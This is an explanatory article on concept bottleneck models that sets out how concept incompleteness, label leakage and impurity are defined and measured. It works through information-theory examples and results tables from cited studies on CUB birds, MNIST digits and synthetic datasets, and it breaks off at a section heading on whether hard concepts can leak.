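# Concept leakage, concept impurity and concept incompleteness in concept bottleneck models

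## Concept bottleneck models and the three failures in brief

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that classifies an input in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties that people can recognise and name, such as "black wings" or "bone spur present". It then predicts the label from those concepts alone. The layer that holds the concepts is called the bottleneck because all the information the model uses about the input has to pass through it. A radiologist can see which findings led to a grade of severe arthritis and overrule any she thinks is wrong.

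Researchers built early versions for faces and animals around 2009, but ordinary networks, which predict labels directly from pixels, soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a simple change to existing classifiers. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a training penalty that pushes each unit towards its concept. This method needs concept annotations only during training.

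The explanations are only as good as the information in the concept layer. The named concepts may leave out something the label depends on (incompleteness). A concept's score may carry information about the label that the true concepts lack (label leakage), or too much information about another named concept (impurity).

### From a photograph to a species

Most experiments on these failures use CUB, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. One crowdworker per photograph, usually not a bird expert, marked which of 312 visual attributes the bird has. Because these marks are noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are marked as having black wings, all crows count as black-winged. They then dropped every attribute that applied to fewer than ten species, which left 112 yes/no concepts.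 Many of these concepts describe the same feature. For example, "wing color" is split into "has red wing", "has brown wing" and so on (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*). The 112 concepts fall into 28 such groups.

Because of the vote, all photographs of a species share one list of concept labels, whatever each photograph shows. For example, a bird whose legs are out of frame still has a leg-colour label. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these species-level labels match the original marks on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

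*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses a reduced version of CUB to study what happens when concepts are missing. This version keeps 7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which gives 22 concepts. The task is still to tell 200 species apart.

When a concept bottleneck model classifies a photograph of a raven, its first part, the concept encoder, receives the pixels (X) and computes one representation per concept, written Ĉ_i for concept number i. In the simplest case, Ĉ_i is a single score. The concept's true yes/no value is C_i, and C without an index stands for the whole set. The second part, the label predictor, receives only the scores and predicts the species (Y). In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, the label predictor is one linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species, and the model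 predicts the species with the highest sum.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, use crows and ravens as an illustration: a black bird with a black beak may count as a crow if it is medium-sized and as a raven if it is large. Suppose, with invented numbers and only four concepts, that the encoder outputs 0.97 for "black wings", 0.95 for "black beak", 0.58 for "medium size" and 0.40 for "large size". Suppose also that both species put weight 1 on each of the two colour concepts, that crow puts weight 3 on medium size, and that raven puts weight 3 on large size. Then

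crow: 0.97 + 0.95 + 3 × 0.58 = 3.66

raven: 0.97 + 0.95 + 3 × 0.40 = 3.12

The softmax function, the usual way to convert such sums into probabilities, gives crow 63% and raven 37% if these are the only two candidates. The model is wrong, and a reader can see from the scores that the error came from its estimate of the bird's size.

The scores in this example are soft, meaning that the encoder passes on its degree of confidence, here as a probability between 0 and 1. Some models instead pass on the logit, the unbounded number from which they compute that probability, which also counts as soft. A hard concept is a yes or no, typically "yes" when the probability is at least 0.5. With hard concepts, the label predictor would receive the raven above simply as medium-sized, and the probability of crow would move to about 95%. Soft scores have the advantage of preserving the encoder's doubt, but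 they can also carry other information. Scores of 0.93 and 0.99 both mean "black wings", and nothing in the design prevents the difference between them from reflecting something besides confidence.

### Three ways of training

The two parts can learn separately or together, and Koh and colleagues compared three schemes.

In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, and the label predictor learns to predict species from the true concept values. The label predictor meets the encoder's imperfect scores for the first time when the finished model runs. In sequential training the encoder learns first, exactly as before, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, so it can adapt to their quirks. Joint training adjusts both parts at once so as to minimise a single sum:

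loss = L_Y(predicted label, true label) + λ · Σ_i L_C(predicted concept i, true concept i)

Each L is a penalty that grows with the error. The concept weight λ sets how heavily a wrong concept is penalized relative to a wrong label. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier because training no longer penalizes wrong concepts. Joint training approaches sequential training when λ is very large. For CUB, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01, which gave the best species accuracy among the settings that kept concept accuracy high.

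On the full CUB dataset, the independent model misidentified the species in 24.0% of test photographs, the sequential model in 24.3% and the joint model in 19.9%. A standard network without concepts was wrong on 17.5%. Joint training therefore closed most of the gap, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the joint model's freedom to modify the concepts in favour of the task. Concept error was about 3% for all three schemes, and slightly lowest for the joint one. About one concept in ten applies to a given bird, so a model that always predicted that every concept was absent would have an error near 10%. These figures don't establish that the joint model's concept scores carry information they shouldn't, but they suggest that ordinary concept accuracy would not reveal this if they did.

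### Corrections, and what a user wants

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its true value at test time and reruns the label predictor. In the raven example, a birdwatcher sees that the bird is large and sets "large size" to 1 and "medium size" to 0. The sums become 1.92 for crow and 4.92 for raven, and the model switches to raven with about 95% confidence. The intervention only changes concept values inside the model and doesn't predict what would happen if a real bird grew.

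Published experiments usually use the dataset's concept labels in place of a human expert's corrections. On CUB, Koh and colleagues corrected a whole group of concepts at a time, reasoning that a person who looks at the wing reports its colour rather than answering a yes/no question for each colour. When the label predictor takes logits as input, there is no natural "true value" to insert, so they used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Interventions can help a great deal. On knee x-rays, with ten concepts and a severity scale from 0 to 3, correcting just two concepts lowered the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Intervenability is how much label accuracy rises as a user corrects more concepts.

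Two later designs widen the bottleneck, mainly to maintain accuracy when the concept list is too short. The concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues represents each concept by a vector instead of one number. For every image, it computes one vector for "concept present" and one for "concept absent", estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture p × (present) + (1 − p) × (absent). A correction sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Other models add a residual channel, a set of unnamed units that the label predictor can use alongside the concepts.

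A user wants three things from any of these models: accurate labels, concept scores that each track only the property they name, and better labels when the user corrects those scores. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) lists nearly the same three as task fidelity, concept fidelity and intervenability, but his concept fidelity is weaker than the second because it requires only that the scores be accurate. Saralajew and colleagues point out that, because CUB's concept labels are set by species, a model could recognise the species, look up its concepts, and reach 100% concept accuracy without checking the image for any of them. Margeloiu and colleagues also require more than Espinosa Zarlenga does in that a user must be able to predict the label from the concepts alone, so even an accurate model fails if its accuracy depends on anything else.

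### Entropy and mutual information

Whether a score carries "something else" is a question about information, and information theory gives it a unit. The entropy of a quantity A, written H(A), measures how uncertain A is before anyone looks:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible values a. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right.

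Mutual information measures how much learning something else reduces that uncertainty: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. Suppose Anna tosses a fair coin behind a screen and calls out the result. If she always tells the truth, her call carries 1 bit of information about the coin. If she calls at random, it carries 0 bits, and if she is right nine times in ten, whichever side comes up, it carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so the coin carries just as much information about the call.

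The conditional version, I(A;B|C), measures the information B adds about A for someone who already knows C. If Ben can't see the coin and just repeats Anna's call, his call alone carries 0.53 bits about the coin but adds nothing for a listener who has heard Anna. Conditioning can also increase the information. If two fair coins are tossed, the first alone carries no information about whether they match, but it carries 1 bit for someone who has seen the second.

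If the 200 bird species were equally common, the label would have an entropy of log₂ 200, about 7.6 bits. A yes/no concept that is true of one bird in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, the same as the biased coin, so it can carry at most 0.47 bits about the species. A soft score doesn't have this limit, because 200 slightly different values, all above 0.9 and all meaning "yes", would in principle be enough to encode the species completely. Real models don't encode the species this neatly, but the gap between 0.47 and 7.6 bits gives an idea of how much extra information a soft score could carry.

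### The three failures, one line each

**Incompleteness** means that the input holds information about the label that the true concepts lack, or I(Y;X|C) > 0. If the concept list covers colours but not size, a crow and a raven have the same concepts, although the photograph may well distinguish them. Incompleteness depends on the data and the choice of concepts, so changing how a model is trained on the same list cannot remove it. It also depends on which annotations are taken as true. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) treats the 112-concept CUB as complete because each species has a unique combination of species-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues call CUB incomplete because the best classifier they trained on the original per-photograph annotations identified only 37.5% of the birds.

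**Label leakage** means that the concept representations hold information about the label that the true concepts lack (I(Y;Ĉ|C) > 0). For example, a model whose concept list omits size might score "black wings" at around 0.93 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. Both birds have black wings, so both scores are right, but the label predictor can still use the difference to tell the birds apart.

**Impurity** means that one concept's representation holds more information about another named concept than the first concept's true value does: I(Ĉ_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j). Black beaks and black wings often occur together, so even a perfect beak score legitimately carries some information about wings. But suppose that, among birds with black beaks, the beak score averages 0.98 when the wings are black and 0.85 when they are brown. Beak colour can't explain that difference, so the extra information about wings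 is impurity.

The three failures are distinct but related. When the concepts are incomplete, label leakage can improve the model's predictions, and the same concept score can be both leaky and impure.

The literature uses these terms less consistently. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, one of the first studies of the problem, use "information leakage" both when concept scores help to predict a label unrelated to the concepts and when one concept's score reveals another concept. The survey by Sinha and Zhang (2025), *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, uses "concept leakage" for any irrelevant information in the concepts. More recent work separates the two kinds of leakage that Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues grouped together. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage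 and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call them concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who disputes that leakage is always harmful, calls them task leakage and inter-concept leakage. Both compare one concept at a time, asking whether I(Ĉ_i;Y) exceeds I(C_i;Y). This differs slightly from the test above, which takes all the true concepts as known.

From here on, label leakage and impurity have the meanings just given, even where the cited papers use different terms. "Hard" and "soft" refer only to the form of the scores. Parisini and colleagues also use "hard" to imply independent training and "soft" to imply joint training, so the training scheme needs to be stated separately when discussing their results.

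## Incompleteness, or what the named concepts leave out

Incompleteness, or I(Y;X|C) > 0, depends on what the input adds to the true concepts. A simpler test would be H(Y|C) > 0, which asks only whether the concepts leave any doubt about the label. That test is too loose, because the input may not settle the doubt either:

H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains given both the concepts and the input. It includes label noise, such as two doctors grading the same x-ray differently.

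Parisini and colleagues give an example where the difference matters. A model recommends cancer treatments from local biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade (how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope). The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't include. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the patients with a given set of biopsy concepts have metastases, and that this alone decides between two treatments. Then H(Y|C) is 1 bit for these patients. If the biopsy image contains no trace of the spread, I(Y;X|C) is 0, because the concepts leave out nothing useful that a model could find in the image, and adding more concepts wouldn't help. But if some texture in the image allows a guess about the spread that is right nine times in ten, I(Y;X|C), the incompleteness, is 0.53 bits. Parisini and colleagues worry that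 a model could encode the presence of metastases in its concept scores, which is only possible if the image contains some trace of them.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) uses a slightly different test in *Position*, the slides for his conference paper. He counts a set of concepts as complete if it holds at least as much information about the label as the input does, or I(X;Y) ≤ I(C;Y). The two tests agree when the concept labels depend only on the input. They can disagree when the annotations contain something the image doesn't show, like the leg colour of a bird whose legs are out of frame. This extra information raises I(C;Y) and can mask the concepts' lack of other information that the image does show.

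None of these quantities involves the model's own concept representations, Ĉ, so a concept set is complete or incomplete before anyone trains a model on it. Espinosa Zarlenga can therefore drop H(Y|C) from the optimisation in a proof about training. Completeness does depend on the task, since a list of colours is enough to tell a crow from a cardinal but not from a raven.

### The completeness score

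The idea predates concept bottleneck models in their current form. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) wanted to explain networks that were already trained. They treated each concept as a direction in a network's internal activations and scored it by how closely the activations for a given input matched that direction. They asked how much of the network's performance they could recover from these scores alone.

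Their answer relies on the notion of a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that loses nothing relevant to a given question. For estimating the bias of a coin from 100 tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. Yeh and colleagues assume that the scores of a complete concept set are a sufficient statistic for the network's prediction. This is the condition I(Y;X|C) = 0 with the network's prediction in place of the true label and its concept scores in place of the annotations. They then measure how close a concept set comes to it:

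completeness = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_model − A_random)

A_concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores, A_model is the accuracy of the full network, and A_random is the accuracy of random guessing. Subtracting A_random gives a completeness score of 0 to concepts that do no better than guessing, and dividing by the full network's margin over guessing gives a score of 1 to concepts that match the network. To estimate A_concepts, Yeh and colleagues trained a small network to map the concept scores back to the original activations, then ran the rest of the original network unchanged. On a set of film reviews, where the full network had an accuracy of 0.9 at telling positive from negative, four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. If random guessing is right half the time, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89 from the four concepts alone.

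Yeh and colleagues note that the same score can describe a dataset without reference to any particular network. This is closer to how researchers use the idea when they study concept bottleneck models, where they ask whether the annotated concepts determine the label.

The number of missing concepts is a poor guide to the score. Yeh and colleagues consider a label that is "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is an independent coin toss. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the label, so the score is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1. By contrast, *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) includes a Sudoku benchmark in which dropping a concept does not lower the score. A model checks a completed board using 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block, and the concept for the last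 row is redundant. If all nine columns are valid, each digit appears nine times on the board, and if the other eight rows are valid, they contain eight of those nine. The last row must then contain each digit once.

Because the score is based only on correct guesses, it can also miss incompleteness that would show up when measured in bits. Suppose a skin lesion's concepts imply a 10% chance of malignancy, and the image would change that to 2% or 30%. The best guess is "benign" at all three probabilities, so the image doesn't improve accuracy, but the difference between 2% and 30% would matter to a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy.

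### Which concept sets are complete

CUB with its usual 112 concepts is complete because the majority vote gave every species its own profile. A bird's profile therefore determines its species, so H(Y|C) is 0 and I(Y;X|C) must be 0 too. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) treats another popular dataset, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), as complete on the same grounds. AwA2 has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, and each kind has one profile of 85 concepts.

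The completeness of CUB comes more from the vote than from the attributes themselves. Saralajew and colleagues got 37.5% accuracy from the original annotations, far below the 82.5% that Koh and colleagues' standard network got from the pixels. The photographs evidently contain a lot of information about the species that is missing from one crowdworker's annotations.

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB and 22 used AwA2. Much of the evidence about these models therefore comes from datasets whose concept sets are complete unless a researcher deliberately removes concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues consider it unclear whether commonly used datasets in general have complete concept sets, since these datasets were not designed for training on concepts.

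Most concept sets are probably incomplete. Annotating *m* concepts costs about *m* times as much as annotating one, and Espinosa Zarlenga adds that it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, think it unrealistic to expect any finite set of human-understandable concepts to describe an arbitrarily complex task completely. A listed concept can also be too coarse. Another benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues consists of drawings of fictional robots whose feet come in five pointed and five flat varieties. If the label depended on the variety, a list whose only foot concept was "pointed feet" would be incomplete.

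Machine-generated lists avoid manual annotation. Typically a language model proposes concepts for the task, and a model trained on images and text scores each image against them. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that these lists are usually incomplete too, because the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own evaluations. This gap suggests incompleteness but doesn't prove it, since errors in scoring the concepts or an overly simple label predictor could also produce it. He also points out that the method only works for concepts that people can put into words and existing models can recognise, which rules out many specialised tasks.

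### The cost in accuracy

A model that passes on only the true concepts cannot do better than the best guess from them. For each combination of concept values c, the best guess is the most common label, so the highest possible accuracy is

Σ_c p(c) · max_y p(y|c)

If crows and ravens share a profile and are equally common, no label predictor can identify more than half of them from the profile.

Parisini and colleagues estimated this ceiling for five datasets by training label predictors on true concept values, with the full concept set and with a reduced one. Three of the datasets are synthetic, and the other two are CUB and HAM10K, whose skin-lesion images the model has to classify as benign or malignant.

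| Dataset | Classes | Concepts kept | Accuracy, full set | Accuracy, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 2 | 2 of 3 | 1.000 | 0.786 |
| dSprites | 8 | 3 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.749 |
| 3dshapes | 12 | 4 of 6 | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| CUB | 200 | 22 of 112 | 1.000 | 0.836 |
| HAM10K | 2 | 10 of 18 | 0.999 | 0.840 |

The dSprites figure is easy to check by hand. Each image shows a square, an ellipse or a heart. The label depends on size and rotation for squares and ellipses, and on position for hearts. Parisini and colleagues removed the two position concepts. The remaining three still determine the label of every square and ellipse, which make up two thirds of the images if the shapes are equally common. A heart could have any of four labels, so a guess is right a quarter of the time. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.75, almost exactly what the trained predictor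 achieved. The missing information is 2 bits for each heart, or 0.67 bits per image on average. All of it counts as incompleteness, because the heart's position is visible in the image.

If several equally common CUB species share a concept profile, a prediction based only on that profile can be right for just one of them. The maximum accuracy is therefore the number of distinct profiles divided by 200, the number of species. An accuracy of 0.836 would correspond to about 167 distinct profiles.

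The reduced concept sets for CUB and HAM10K give nearly the same accuracy, but the HAM10K set has lost more of its advantage over random guessing. Guessing is right 0.5% of the time for CUB's 200 species and 50% of the time for HAM10K's two diagnoses. The completeness formula, with the full concept set's accuracy in place of a network's, gives about 0.84 for CUB and 0.68 for HAM10K.

These are upper limits for a model that always gets the concepts right, and real models do worse. On the same 22-concept version of CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga's independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds. Most of the gap from 83.6% probably comes from mistakes in the predicted concepts, although his label predictor was also simpler than the one Parisini and colleagues used. Such mistakes matter more when the list is short, because two similar species may then differ in only one concept. With 112 concepts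 they may differ in several, so one wrong score needn't change the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga also trained soft-score models on CUB with concept lists of different lengths. Shortening the list hurt independently trained models more than jointly trained ones. Joint training can adjust the scores to make up for missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the concept weight λ. Their jointly trained models lost accuracy on the reduced concept sets when the weight was high, but were about as accurate as with the full sets when it was low. If a model stays accurate with a shorter concept list, that is therefore no evidence that the list was enough.

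### What to do about an incomplete set

One option is to accept the loss. Almudévar and colleagues propose a training method that removes information unrelated to the concepts, and they acknowledge that it necessarily lowers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. Whether this is tolerable depends on the task, since a drop from 100% to 84% would matter to a dermatologist but may not matter much to a birdwatcher.

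Adding concepts is the only option that removes the incompleteness, but someone has to work out which concepts are missing and pay to have them annotated. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking whether more concepts are needed before building a model, by training label predictors of increasing complexity on the true concepts. If none of these predictors is accurate enough and no further annotations are available, they conclude that the task isn't suitable for a concept-based model with the data at hand.

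Espinosa Zarlenga considers that too strict, because it would rule out most realistic tasks. Citing user studies, he argues that a large loss of accuracy is highly undesirable even in exchange for interpretability. He would let the label predictor use information from the input that the true concepts lack. On the 22-concept CUB, a model with 500 unnamed units beside the concepts identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. Marcou and colleagues also add such a residual channel, though they describe an unconstrained one as inscrutable and prone to leakage. Even without such a channel, soft concept scores can carry extra information to the label predictor.

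## Label leakage, or what a concept score says beyond its concept

Information about the label can enter a soft concept score in two ways. Some enters by accident, because an encoder trained only on concepts still gives different scores to different images of the same concept. Joint training adds more, because the training loss falls when the scores help predict the label.

### How scores preserve the layout of the data

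An encoder usually turns a logit into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). The inputs with a logit of 0, and so a probability of 0.5, form the concept's decision boundary. In the simplest encoder, which takes a weighted sum of input features, the logit is proportional to the distance from that boundary:

logit = w · x + b = ‖w‖ × (signed distance of x from the boundary)

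Here x is the vector of features, w is the vector of weights, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and b is a constant. The sigmoid gives different logits different probabilities, so the probability also determines the distance. Rounding the score to yes or no would preserve only which side of the boundary the input is on.

The earlier "black wings" scores of 0.93 for crows and 0.99 for ravens could arise in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoder's logit is 0.2 × (*d* − 20), where *d* is the percentage of the photograph that is dark. A crow that darkens 33% of the photograph gets a logit of 2.6 and a score of 0.93. A larger raven that darkens 43% gets a logit of 4.6 and a score of 0.99. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, and the encoder was trained without species labels. But the scores also reflect the bird's size, so a label predictor trained on them can tell the two species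 apart with just a threshold between the two values.

In a deep network, the boundary is curved and the score tracks distance less exactly. Several scores together can still act as coordinates, much as the distances from two walls fix a position in a room. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this on synthetic data with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, where the line between the two labels cut across the concepts. A network given the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. They then trained a concept bottleneck model sequentially, so the encoder was trained without the labels. The encoder's concept predictions were only 87.0% accurate, but the label predictor reached 95.9% accuracy from its outputs, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. A plot of the encoder's outputs showed that they mostly preserved the original layout of the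 data.

That result used unbounded outputs. With sigmoid outputs, label accuracy dropped to 89.5%, because the sigmoid distorted the layout and made the boundary harder for the label predictor to learn. The concepts and the task were the same in both cases, so Mahinpei and colleagues warn against treating a model's label accuracy as evidence of how closely its concepts relate to the label.

### Odd or even, from fours and fives

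In their best-known experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues use concepts that should be useless for the task. The model must decide whether a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image dataset, is odd or even. The only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every four and five from the training and test data, so the true value of each concept is "no" for every image. The remaining digits are half odd and half even, so a label predictor given the true concept values could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

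Training was again sequential. The encoder, with two hidden layers of 128 units, first learned the two concepts. It was then fixed, and a label predictor of the same design learned to predict odd or even from the two concept probabilities. The predictor was right on 69% of the test images. For an evenly split yes/no label, this accuracy requires the concept probabilities to contain at least 1 − H(0.69) = 0.11 bits of information about the label, where H(0.69) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 69% of the time. The true concepts contain 0 bits about the label, so all of this information is label leakage.

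To find out where the information came from, they computed the direction along which the images varied most. An image's position along this direction predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with that position. Both scores therefore contained partial information about a feature that happens to separate odd digits from even ones.

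Mahinpei and colleagues explain this leakage by distance from the decision boundary, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation well. The training data contained no fours or fives, so the encoder had no examples from the other side of either boundary. It could only learn to give every image a low score, and the leaked information must lie in how low each score was. The synthetic data, which included examples of every concept, fit the explanation better.

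A further experiment, which replaced the concepts with random ones, does the same. They used only images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight, and labelled an image "true" if the weighted sum of its pixels fell below a random threshold. An encoder learned to predict these labels, and a label predictor learned to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's soft scores. For comparison, they trained another network on the yes/no values of the same concepts. The table gives average accuracies over ten runs.

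| Random concepts | Yes/no values | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network given the pixels reached 99% accuracy. With 100 soft scores, the model recovered most of the useful information in the images from concepts that mean nothing to a person. With yes/no values, accuracy levelled off at about 78%. This was above chance probably because all the pixel weights were between 0 and 1, so each sum roughly measured the amount of ink, and the digit 1 usually takes less ink than the digit 0.

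Scores can retain information that is useless for the task. Almudévar and colleagues tested this in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* using Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images, with the object's shape as the label. They left orientation out of the concepts and treated it as irrelevant to the label. Compared with knowing the true concepts alone, the representations in a standard concept bottleneck model reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6% of its total entropy. In a network without concepts, the reduction was 42.7%. Although the label gave no incentive to preserve orientation, nothing in the training penalised keeping it.

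### What joint training adds

Margeloiu and colleagues had reported slightly earlier that concept scores contain information beyond their concepts. According to Mahinpei and colleagues, Margeloiu's group attributed this to joint training and suggested training the encoder without the label. The digit experiments show that soft scores still leak when the encoder is trained this way, although joint training can make the leakage much worse.

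Leakage arises because it can reduce the total loss. Suppose that crows and ravens are equally common, that both have black wings, and that the concept list omits size. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. If every bird scores 0.99 for "black wings", the label predictor can do no better than chance, and its average penalty is ln 2, or 0.69. Now suppose that training lowers the score for crows to 0.93. The concept penalty for each crow rises from 0.01 to 0.07, an average increase of about 0.03 over all the birds. The label predictor can now use the score to distinguish the species, so its penalty can fall almost to zero.

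At λ = 0.01, the concept weight that Koh and colleagues chose for CUB, the change adds 0.0003 to the weighted concept loss and cuts the label loss by up to 0.69. Even at λ = 10, it adds only 0.3. At higher λ, the scores could move closer together, for example to 0.985 and 0.99, and the label predictor could compensate by giving the difference more weight. Concept accuracy would not change, because all these scores are well above 0.5.

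In Parisini and colleagues' smallest example, a model learns two yes/no concepts, and the label is "yes" if at least one of them is present. They compared the scores for concept 1 in three models. In an independently trained model with hard concepts, the encoder's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, apart from a cluster of uncertain scores near 0.5. In a jointly trained soft model with λ = 1, the scores also varied with the label and the other concept, although concept accuracy was essentially the same. With λ = 0.01, the distribution of scores looked more like the label's than the concept's.

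Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, also found less leakage as λ increased, though they call this experiment preliminary and used only synthetic data. Parisini and colleagues found that raising the concept weight reduced leakage in their soft and logit models but did not eliminate it. Beyond a weight of about 10, the models either learned the task poorly or began to leak more.

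Without joint training, only the geometric mechanism remains, and a sequentially trained label predictor can use any information that mechanism preserves. In independent training, the soft scores contain the same information, but the label predictor has had no chance to learn what a difference between 0.93 and 0.99 means. This fits the finding that independently trained models lose the most accuracy when the concept list gets shorter.

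### What counts as label leakage

Researchers agree that the digit model leaks, but their definitions give different answers in less extreme cases.

Parisini and colleagues use the per-concept test, I(Ĉ_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y). Their concepts-task leakage score, CTL, expresses the excess as a share of the label's entropy:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)] / H(Y))

The score for the whole model is the average of its concepts' scores. Part of the evidence for CTL is that it correlates with how badly models respond to human corrections.

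In their two-concept task, suppose that each concept is an independent coin toss. The label is then "yes" three times in four and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing the true value of concept 1 removes 0.31 of those bits. Suppose also that the encoder scores concept 1 at 0.9 when it is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present and 0.1 when neither is. With a cut-off of 0.5, the score always classifies concept 1 correctly. But the label is "yes" exactly when the score is above 0.25, so knowing the score removes all 0.81 bits, and CTL_1 is (0.81 − 0.31) / 0.81 = 0.62.

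Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider the whole bottleneck at once. Their measure is the conditional information from the opening definition of label leakage:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

Makonnen and colleagues use the same quantity. By this measure, the two-concept model has no label leakage, because the true concepts already determine the label. The only extra information in the score for concept 1 is the value of concept 2, which is impurity.

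Ragkousis and Parbhoo apply the measure using decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes/no questions. They first build a tree from the true concepts, ending each branch when no further question about those concepts usefully separates the examples. They then allow questions about the soft scores of the concepts already used on that branch. Suppose a branch ends with 40 crows and 40 ravens, all with black wings. Splitting them by whether the "black wings" score exceeds 0.96 might put 36 crows and 4 ravens in one group and 4 crows and 36 ravens in the other. Uncertainty about the species would then fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The 0.53-bit reduction is leakage, and the tree shows which birds it affects.

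The per-concept comparison can miss leakage that the whole-bottleneck measure would detect. If a score is often wrong about its concept, it loses information about the label, which can offset the information it gains through leakage. Parisini and colleagues interpret a negative difference as poor concept learning and set CTL to zero in that case. CTL also can't detect information that is available only from several scores together, just as looking at one coin isn't enough to tell whether two coins match.

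In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar and colleagues propose a stricter condition that doesn't involve the label. Once a concept's true value is known, its representation should contain no further information about the input, or I(Ĉ_i;X|C_i) = 0. A "black wings" score that varied with the background would fail even if the background had nothing to do with the species. So would a score that was lower for blurred photographs, although most users would consider that a reasonable expression of doubt. A deterministic encoder could satisfy the condition only by giving a single score to every image with black wings and a single score to every image without them, so for real photographs the condition is better understood as a target than as a test a model could pass.

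Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define leakage in causal rather than statistical terms. They assume that a set of underlying factors generates each image, and they describe leakage as a lack of disentanglement, in which part of the representation responds to more than the one factor it should encode. A related condition is the separation of content from style. To test it, an experimenter would hold the content factors fixed, set the style factors to other values, and measure how far the distribution of the representation shifts. The measure takes the largest shift that a change of style causes for each value of the content, then averages over those values. Content and style are separated only if this average is zero.

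In the general definition, content is whatever matters for the task. In a concept bottleneck, the named concepts must count as content and everything else as style, even useful properties missing from the concept list. The separation fails if changing a bird's size while keeping its named concepts fixed changes its "black wings" score. The condition must hold in the worst case, so a single rare background that shifts the score violates it, whereas mutual information gives rare cases little weight.

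Three cases show where the definitions differ. In each, the score for a concept is right about the concept but also reveals something else.

| What the score also reveals | Per concept (CTL) | Whole bottleneck, I(Y;Ĉ&#124;C) | Nothing beyond the concept | Content and style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird's size, which the list omits and the label depends on | leakage | leakage | leakage | leakage |
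| Another named concept, as in the two-concept task | leakage | no leakage | leakage | no leakage |
| A background unrelated to the label | no leakage | no leakage | leakage | leakage |

The last column treats all the named concepts together as content. The second case would also fail the stronger requirement of disentanglement, which Marconato and colleagues also define. The whole-bottleneck measure is the narrowest of the four and the only one that isolates what a model gains from leakage when its concept list is incomplete. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing this measure by the incompleteness, I(Y;X|C), to get the fraction of the missing information that has leaked.

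### Whether hard concepts can leak

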